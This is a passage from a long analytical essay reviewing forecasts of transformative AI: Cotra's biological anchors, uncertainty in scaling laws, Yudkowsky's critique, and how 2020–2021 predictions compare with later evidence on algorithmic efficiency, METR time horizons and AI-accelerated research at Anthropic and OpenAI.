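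A catapulted network would perform badly until near the end of training and would memorise little. Gwern thinks this could explain why people forget so much and develop so slowly, and why language models that remember huge amounts of text still fail on inputs altered to fool them. The poor early performance would also explain how scaling laws could fail to account for the method, because researchers usually choose a training recipe based on small, short runs and would reject one that looks poor until the end.

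The idea is speculative, and Gwern rates it "unlikely", the fifth of eight grades from "certain" to "impossible". The proposed test is to train models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps and see how well they do difficult arithmetic and image classification. If they did well, that would be strong evidence that the known laws apply to only one training recipe. Even then, a lifetime of data might not contain enough to make the network transformative.

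The next table divides the 15% among the four kinds of error. The numbers are again illustrative.

| What is wrong | Probability | Chance of TAI in that case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exponents, by enough to matter | 3% | 2% | 0.06 points |
| The curve bends outside the measured range | 4% | 10% | 0.4 points |
| The laws hold for only one recipe | 5% | 30% | 1.5 points |
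| Loss is the wrong measure | 3% | 20% | 0.6 points |

Together these contribute about 2.6 percentage points, for a total of 4.3% instead of 7.7%. The average chance of TAI given an error is 17%. With the 15% divided this way, the average would reach 40% only if the network were certain to be transformative whenever the laws held for just one recipe. The 40% used in the worked case therefore favors Shorty.

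Evidence from elephants and pilot whales is another reason to prefer the lower figure. It does not depend on scaling laws, so it still counts if the laws fail. Ord and colleagues point out that an independent argument reduces the risk that a flaw in the original argument goes unnoticed. But the animal evidence is weak, because the synapse counts are uncertain and no whale has been educated the way humans are.

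### How often the laws have changed

The short history of scaling laws gives a rough base rate for error, with two major revisions so far. Hoffmann's team replaced Kaplan's law in 2022, and Besiroglu's team refitted Hoffmann's formula in 2024. For a compute-optimal network with 10^14 parameters, switching from Kaplan's law to 20 tokens per parameter multiplied the required compute by about 1,500. The refit gave a requirement about 40 times lower than Hoffmann's published constants did, but it agreed well with the 20-token ratio.

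An estimate made with the latest formula in 2020 or 2022 would have changed by more than a factor of ten after later work. But under all three sets of constants, the brain-sized network trained on a lifetime of data predicts text worse than GPT-3.

Laplace's rule of succession turns a small record like this into a probability by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. For the chance that the next revision changes the compute-optimal requirement by more than a factor of ten, two out of two becomes three out of four, or 75%. For the chance that it overturns the conclusion about a lifetime of data, zero out of two becomes one out of four, or 25%. The 25% is close enough to the 15% in the worked case to make 15% look reasonable, but this is weak support because the 25% comes mostly from the imaginary cases.

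We also can't infer much about a brain from such a narrow sample. The refit used the same training runs as the formula it corrected, so the two revisions aren't independent. Both corrected mistakes in how researchers ran or analysed experiments on text, which is weak evidence of how often an entirely different recipe works better. Counting revisions also leaves out the cases where the scaling laws held, such as GPT-3 staying on the 2020 curve at more than 100 times the size of the earlier models.

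### Cotra's weights

Cotra was uncertain which method was right, so she divided her probability among six anchors and a seventh case in which all of them are too low. The weights below are from her report, and the medians are from Epoch AI's summary. The summary swaps two of her weights, giving 15% to short horizons and 20% to long ones.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
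|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience per sample | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with a horizon of years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 1,000 to a million seconds per sample | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
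| Neural network, long horizon | A million to a billion seconds per sample | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution anchor predicts | None given | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors and the genome anchor, which together have 75% of the weight, all use a scaling law to estimate the amount of training data. The last row covers only the possibility that TAI would need more compute than the evolution anchor predicts, so it is not Cotra's probability that her framework is wrong. In that case, she assumes that TAI will not arrive this century. She thought 25% might be defensible for this row but could not see how someone would defend 50%.

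Kokotajlo discussed the question with a reviewer of the report who thought it about 50% likely that the brain has some special architecture that even rerunning evolution would fail to find. Kokotajlo thought even 5% was generous. The reviewer argued that disagreement over this number could matter more than everything else in the calculation, and the gap between 5% and 50% supports this.

Cotra gives the lifetime anchor a 5% probability, which is the closest she comes to stating a probability for Shorty's claim. She describes two ways the anchor could be right. The more plausible one, in her view, is a model much smaller than the brain that learns from short tasks. The other is a large model, with perhaps 10^15 parameters, whose designers find a way within two to five years to train it on much less data than usual. Only the large model resembles Shorty's network, so her probability for X should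 be below 5%. That is lower than the 7.7% in the worked case and may be close to the 4.3% from considering each kind of error separately.

In their 2021 exchange, Kokotajlo gave 50% to short horizons, 20% to medium and 10% to long, while Shah gave 30%, 40% and 10%. Each left 20% for everything else. In trial runs with all the weight on short horizons, Shah's median was 2041 and Kokotajlo's was 2031, so Shah's usual median must have been around 2051. The ten-year gap between the trial results suggests that the other inputs the two men had changed mattered as much as the horizon weights.

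Kokotajlo and Shah also gave probabilities for a question close to the one about loss. If a model trained only to predict text became highly skilled at all the benchmarks in Finnveden's charts, would that be because it had the kind of general intelligence that matters for TAI? Kokotajlo gave this about 25%. Shah said 10% or 20%, and later used 15%. Shah thought this difference might explain half of their disagreement about short horizons.

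A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay found a further problem with the neural-network anchors. A forecaster using them assumes that TAI needs a network of about the brain's size, then uses the scaling law to find how much data makes a network that large worthwhile. The assumed size determines the standard of performance, but ideally the forecaster would choose the standard first and work out the size from it. If a lower standard is enough for TAI, even the correct exponents will give the wrong amount of data.

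The commenter also warned against reading anything into the numbers of parameters and data points both being about 10^15. If a data point were one pass through the model, or about 1,000 tokens, instead of a single token, the same law would give 10^12 data points. An error in converting units can therefore be as large as an error in the law.

Changing the weights moves the final date less than one might expect. Cotra's forecast was a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review, the blogger Scott Alexander raised the lifetime anchor from 5% to 20%, dropped the genome anchor, and changed several assumptions about growth, spending and the cost of compute. Together, these changes moved the median only to about 2065. Some of them offset others, and Cotra expected affordable compute to grow so quickly that a factor of 1,000 in the compute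 required would shift the date by decades, not centuries. This stability is little evidence that the framework is right, and Alexander's follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety, rejects the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy. He mainly argues that forecasters don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first human-level AI will use it, so they have no reason to expect the two to use similar amounts. He points out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict when AI will arrive by asking when engineers will be able to supply a computer with 20 watts.

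The dialogue's version of Open Philanthropy replies that Cotra already allows for better algorithms by assuming that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky answers that this treats progress as doing the same thing with less compute. If human-level AI arrives in 2040, he expects it to come from a method nobody knew in 2021, which will use computation differently. At Cotra's rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers should then have been able to reproduce any 2021 result with 2006 methods and 50 times as much compute, which Yudkowsky considers absurd.

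Alexander collected many of the replies to this argument. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy, argued that compute had grown by many powers of ten while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, so compute probably explained more of the progress, partly because researchers need plenty of it to discover new methods. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm improves with more compute only up to a point, after which new algorithms allow progress to continue. The overall trend can therefore be steady even though no single method would have sustained it.

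Paul Christiano offered evidence from chess programs. Modern algorithms could have matched the 1995 computer champion with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of matching it by far more than 1,000 times. By this measure, hardware improved much more than software. But software looked far more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old algorithms could not make good use of the extra compute.

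The chess evidence supports Shulman's claim that compute is a useful guide to progress, but also Yudkowsky's claim that a constant rate of halving can't describe what old methods would achieve. An estimate of the compute needed "with 2020 algorithms" may be meaningless if those algorithms stop improving before they reach TAI.

Holden Karnofsky replied for Open Philanthropy that Yudkowsky wrongly gave the impression that the framework assumes TAI will come from modern machine-learning methods. Karnofsky distinguished between bounding the date of TAI and pinpointing it. If training a huge model would work by a certain date, a cleverer method could only bring TAI sooner. This defence is fair as long as training a huge model would work, but otherwise the calculation gives no upper bound on the date.

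Yudkowsky also thinks that Cotra's dates are too late. He places the training compute needed somewhere between that of evolution, which searches blindly, and that of childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as possible from each experience. He expects new methods to bring AI closer to childhood and reduce the compute it needs. His imaginary opponents answer that a new method might need more compute, or take decades to discover. They could cite his own example, the roboticist Hans Moravec, who he says predicted human-level AI by about 2010 because he underestimated the compute needed for training. Moravec was more cautious in his 1988 book, where he expected a supercomputer with the brain's power before 2010 and the same power in a $1,000 computer by 2030.

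Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts that AI Impacts had collected, and it matched the law poorly until he removed all predictions of dates after 2100. After that, the median forecast was 25 years ahead. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of a forecast of about 30 years, but it doesn't identify an error in Cotra's calculation.

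The objection is weaker for X than for the date of TAI. A completely new algorithm might produce TAI in a network much smaller than the brain, or in something other than a neural network. Either would make Cotra's date wrong without making Shorty right. Yudkowsky's argument should therefore raise a forecaster's probability of surprises in general much more than the probability that a brain-sized network trained on one lifetime of experience would be transformative.

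### Common mistakes

Forecasters can easily count algorithmic progress twice. Cotra's compute requirements are for the algorithms of 2020, and she then reduces them each year as algorithms improve. At one halving every two to three years, a decade of progress reduces the requirement by a factor of 10 to 32. A forecaster who lowers the starting estimate from 10^32 to 10^31 FLOP because they expect better methods, and then also applies the yearly reduction, has counted the same improvement twice. Shah raised this point when Kokotajlo suggested that more sophisticated training might bring general intelligence closer. Shah agreed that training would keep improving, but said the model already included that. Gwern's recipe belongs in the error term only to the extent that it would exceed the usual rate of progress.

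Uncertainty about the scaling laws raises a 2% probability because there is much more room above 2% than below it. But a median requirement of 10^33 FLOP could be far too high or far too low, so doubts about the method should widen the range without necessarily moving the median. To move the median, a forecaster needs a reason to expect the error to go a particular way, such as Yudkowsky's argument about childhood.

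A scaling law can be wrong without the model being transformative, and confusing the two is probably the most tempting mistake. In the worked case, there is a 15% probability that the laws do not apply, but only a 6% probability that they do not apply and the network is transformative. For example, Kaplan's law did turn out to be wrong, and correcting it raised the estimate of the compute needed for the brain-sized network by a factor of about 1,500.

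## Checking the estimates against models built since 2020

We can now check several of the predictions that Kokotajlo, Shah and Cotra made in 2020 and 2021. Shorty's claim remains untested because nobody has trained a brain-sized network on a lifetime of experience.

| Prediction | Made by | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A brain-sized network trained for a lifetime will be transformative after a few years' work | Shorty | Untested |
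| Models will be extremely useful before they are transformative | Shah | Right so far |
| Networks will not learn from as little data as people do | Shah | Right so far |
| Existing techniques can cut the data requirement by several powers of ten | AI researchers Kokotajlo had talked to | Much smaller gains so far |
| Nobody will train a GPT-3-level model for $1,000 by early 2022 | Shah | Right |
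| Somebody will train one with a hundredth of GPT-3's compute by 2030 | Kokotajlo and Shah | Probably true already |
| Algorithms will become about 1.3 times more efficient each year | Cotra | Too low, since the measured rate is about 3 |
| TAI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2052 | Cotra | Open, but Cotra now expects it sooner |

### Size

GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, released the year before. If the largest models had grown even tenfold a year after that, they would have matched the brain's 2 × 10^14 synapses in 2023. Instead, the leading models seem to have a few trillion parameters at most, and the open ones use only a small share of their parameters on each token.

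These smaller models already do much of what people expected from brain-sized ones. Finnveden, for example, expected a model about as large as Cotra's median to handle customer service and routine research assistance. People now use models with about a hundredth of the brain's parameters for both, and for programming tasks that would take an expert hours.

DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient example because its developers published its size. It scored 88.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions covering 57 subjects, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 90% for human experts. It has about four times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only a fifth as many on each token. It was trained on about 50 times as much text, with ten times the compute. Exam scores overstate the ability of a model trained on textbooks, so this result does not make DeepSeek-V3 an expert in all 57 subjects. It does show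 how much a developer could gain after 2020 with only a fourfold increase in parameters.

Developers had good reasons to stop scaling parameters alone. Hoffmann's team had shown that the largest models of the time were too big for the amount of data they were trained on. Larger models also cost more to run, and reinforcement learning adds to this cost because the model has to generate a huge number of attempts during training.

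Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI was getting more improvement per FLOP from reinforcement learning and other training after the text-prediction stage, and it could expand that training faster on a smaller model. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-5.

None of this refutes Shah's guess that a network about the size of the brain, or somewhat smaller, would be enough for TAI. TAI requires more than usefulness, and no model of any size has achieved it.

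### Cotra's growth rates

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander credits Cotra with predicting that progress would come from compute and would be smooth enough to measure. He thinks her forecast date was about twenty years too late mainly because of one input.

His numbers come from John Crox, who in 2025 checked a later version of the model against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Tom Davidson built that version in 2023 by adding the effect of AI on AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the yearly growth that the two forecasters assumed with the growth Epoch AI measured. The last row of the table is the product of the other two rows.

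| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is the expected total divided by 1.3. That 3.6 appears in two places is a coincidence.)

Effective compute takes 1.8 years to grow tenfold at the expected rate and slightly less than one year at the measured rate. After five years, the two differ by a factor of about 230. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest arose because Cotra and Davidson ignored the possibility that developers would train each model for longer. They were close on spending and on the price of computation, which was hard to foresee in 2020.

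Cotra wrote in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved every 16 months and was 44 times lower by 2019. She slowed the rate to one halving every two to three years, because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test like this one but not for a transformative task that no model could yet do.

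Her adjustment worsened an error that was already there. A halving every 16 months is a gain of 1.7 times a year, still far below three. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for AlexNet's task, while far more remained for the hard tasks at the frontier.

The figure of three is a rough estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months. Their interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues traced most of the gain to changes that help large models much more than small ones, such as the switch to the transformer, the type of network nearly all language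 models now use. By their account, small models have improved far more slowly, so a yearly rate that fits frontier models may overstate the gains for small training runs.

With Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's version of the model puts human-level AI at around 2030. This is limited support for the model, because the new data show how fast developers are approaching the compute that TAI requires, but not how much compute that is. Cotra's anchors for that amount are as uncertain as before, since nobody has built TAI. Crox also did his calculation when forecasts of around 2030 were already common, so agreement with them is weak evidence that the model works.

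Cotra's worry about transformative tasks also still applies. The measured rate of three is for text prediction, which thousands of engineers have been working to optimise. For this reason, Shah expected in 2021 that models like GPT-3 would become cheaper faster than Cotra's general rate. If progress towards AI that can do research or management has been slower than progress in predicting text, the corrected date is too early.

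Alexander draws a more practical lesson about uncertainty from Cotra's forecast, which gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical median in today's forecasts. He cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Using a range of values would have spread the dates out and might have revealed how much the forecast depended on the rate of algorithmic progress. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist came close to finding the problem in 2022, when he pointed out how little research supported that part of the forecast.

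### Objections to the review

A rebuttal posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, denies that one bad input explains the failure. Its author grants that rough estimates often work. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But cancellation doesn't help when one factor is wrong by many powers of ten, and the author thinks nobody in 2020 knew enough about the compute TAI requires to estimate it more closely than that.

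The author argues that averaging several anchors helps only if the method that produced them was sound, and takes the evolution anchor, with its trillions of nematodes, as a sign that it wasn't. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one (a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days) barely changes the date. The rebuttal compares this to an economist who reaches a sensible forecast of 2.5% growth by an absurd method, taking the middle of a range that runs from the Second Coming to the arrival of aliens.

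The two also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new paradigm has arrived. Each generation of GPT models up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more training compute than the last, whereas GPT-5 used at most about ten times more than GPT-4. Yet progress sped up, largely because models learned to reason at length before answering. The rebuttal counts this as the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. Alexander thinks the trend did change around 2024, but that no insight behind it was large enough to count as a new paradigm. A commenter supported Cotra by pointing out that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how much it can add to the many orders of magnitude gained from training.

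Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but the record so far gives less support to his reason, which was that researchers would discover something better if the existing methods were going to take that long. On Alexander's account, the existing methods succeeded sooner. Long reasoning is a new way to use a language model, but the model is still a large network trained to predict text.

Alexander also uses METR's measurements to reject the shortest of Cotra's horizons, because models can already do tasks that take people hours and still aren't transformative. But METR's horizon and Cotra's are different quantities, so this doesn't settle which anchor is right.

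Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 powers of ten worse than the brain, give or take one. She based this partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and on the energy efficiency of a computer chip. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph observed that most of these reference points have little to do with machine learning in 2020, so someone using them in 2000 or 2040 would have reached a very similar number.

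The forecast starts from a requirement for 2020 and lowers it every year, so if the starting figure doesn't belong to a particular year, the final date isn't reliable. Misdating the figure by ten years changes the requirement by a factor of 14 at Cotra's rate of 1.3 times a year, and by a factor of 59,000 at the measured rate of three times a year. Correcting the growth rate has therefore made this weakness much more serious. Alexander asked his readers whether everyone had missed it.

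### The bets

Shah's offer of ten-to-one odds covered the year after January 2021. He would have won, since no one is known to have trained a model as good as GPT-3 for $1,000 by early 2022. Doing so would still be difficult now. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, $1,000 buys about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/430 of the compute used to train GPT-3. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from mid-2020, they would have closed that gap around the end of 2025, but the trend may not hold for such small training runs.

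Both men expected a hundredfold reduction by 2030, so they never bet on it. It would have taken until about 2037 at Cotra's rate, but at a threefold reduction each year it takes a little over four years, until late 2024.

Actual training runs are a better test than the trend. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 280 billion tokens of carefully filtered web text. It scored 50.8% on MMLU, seven points more than GPT-3, with about one twenty-sixth of the compute. The filter favoured text that resembles good answers to questions, which probably helps more on an exam than on other tasks. So the public evidence from 2024 shows a large part of the hundredfold reduction, and more than three years remain for the rest.

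The same run shows why compute efficiency and data efficiency need separate scores. The newer model trained on almost as many tokens as GPT-3, which used 300 billion, so nearly all the reduction in compute came from having 25 times fewer parameters. The researchers also had to collect far more text than they used, because they threw most of it away.

Kokotajlo's contacts had also claimed that known techniques could reduce the *data* requirement by several powers of ten. Developers have instead used more data, and the largest training sets for open models are now more than 100 times the size of GPT-3's, because adding text cost less than adding parameters. Large savings in data may still be possible, since few developers tried to save data while there was more to collect. But the roughly fivefold gain that Kim's team achieved on general text is well short of what Kokotajlo's contacts had claimed,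 and the gap between the size of training sets and the number of words a person encounters in a lifetime has widened.

### Task horizons and capability scores

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR estimated it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. These figures predate a correction that lowered some recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

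These gains surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. In January 2026, Cotra, by then at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She did not take this estimate literally, because the suite had few long tasks and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

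ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times could still make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

However, the same multiple on METR's scale is harder to achieve at some points than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the early part of the trend less impressive and the later part more impressive.

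In November, METR released a new version in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version includes much longer tasks and more tasks that call for judgement. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

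Coding agents handle shorter tasks in work inside AI companies than on METR's benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents therefore succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly two or three hours, compared with at least 16 hours on METR's benchmark for a model tested months earlier.

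In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He says that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He also finds that the gap between the forecasts and OpenAI's internal results grew between June and October. This comparison could hide some progress, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. But that would not account for all of a gap this large in what agents can currently be trusted to do.

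The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gives 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. By Epoch AI's measure, scores have risen about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, they have risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

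Gregory Lewis argues in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another. A small rise in score might reflect a huge gain in real ability, or almost none. If he is right, we can say that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5, but not that progress between them was as fast as progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

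### Output, jobs and research speed

Present AI fails the economic tests for TAI. US output grew by between 2% and 3% in both 2024 and 2025, while Cotra's definition requires about 32%. AI is just as far from meeting Karnofsky's test of half the world's wages. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford reported in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. If AI caused that fall, it is serious for those young workers, but they are a very small part of the labour market. New technologies usually take years to spread, so these figures are better evidence of AI's effect so far than of what existing models could eventually do.

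An early sign of transformation would most likely appear in AI research, since Karnofsky's PASTA is a system that automates science and technology. In August 2026, Anthropic said AI had clearly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. In September, it still found no sustained doubling of its pace.

In November, METR reached a different conclusion after its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. According to the results quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training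 compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The September verdict of "less than two" and the November verdict of "about two" described nearly the same number. Infobae notes that Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

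There are reasons to treat that number with caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists results from 1.1 to 2.9 times for other reasonable analyses, and 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Lewis's objection also applies, because "twice as fast" means little if the points on the index are not equal steps. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is also only 17% above Epoch AI's trend.

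Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

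Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. Those using its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these informal polls little weight. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish, and may be writing code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI.

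Even a true doubling would not meet Karnofsky's test for science, which requires AI to perform all the functions of human scientists. METR learned that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and does not yet replace them. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring a training run but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models. Specialists there credited people with most of the key ideas behind the latest models.

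A doubling may matter more as a warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. It also quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's public report "is missing too much". The newsletter *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

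In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that these reactions tend to merge. He now thinks AI will automate AI research much sooner than he had expected, because it is already better at the work and improving faster. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling without any obvious shortage of compute rules out the strongest claims that compute holds research back, but a shortage could still come later. Some improvements to algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case even a fully automated laboratory would have to wait for bigger computers.
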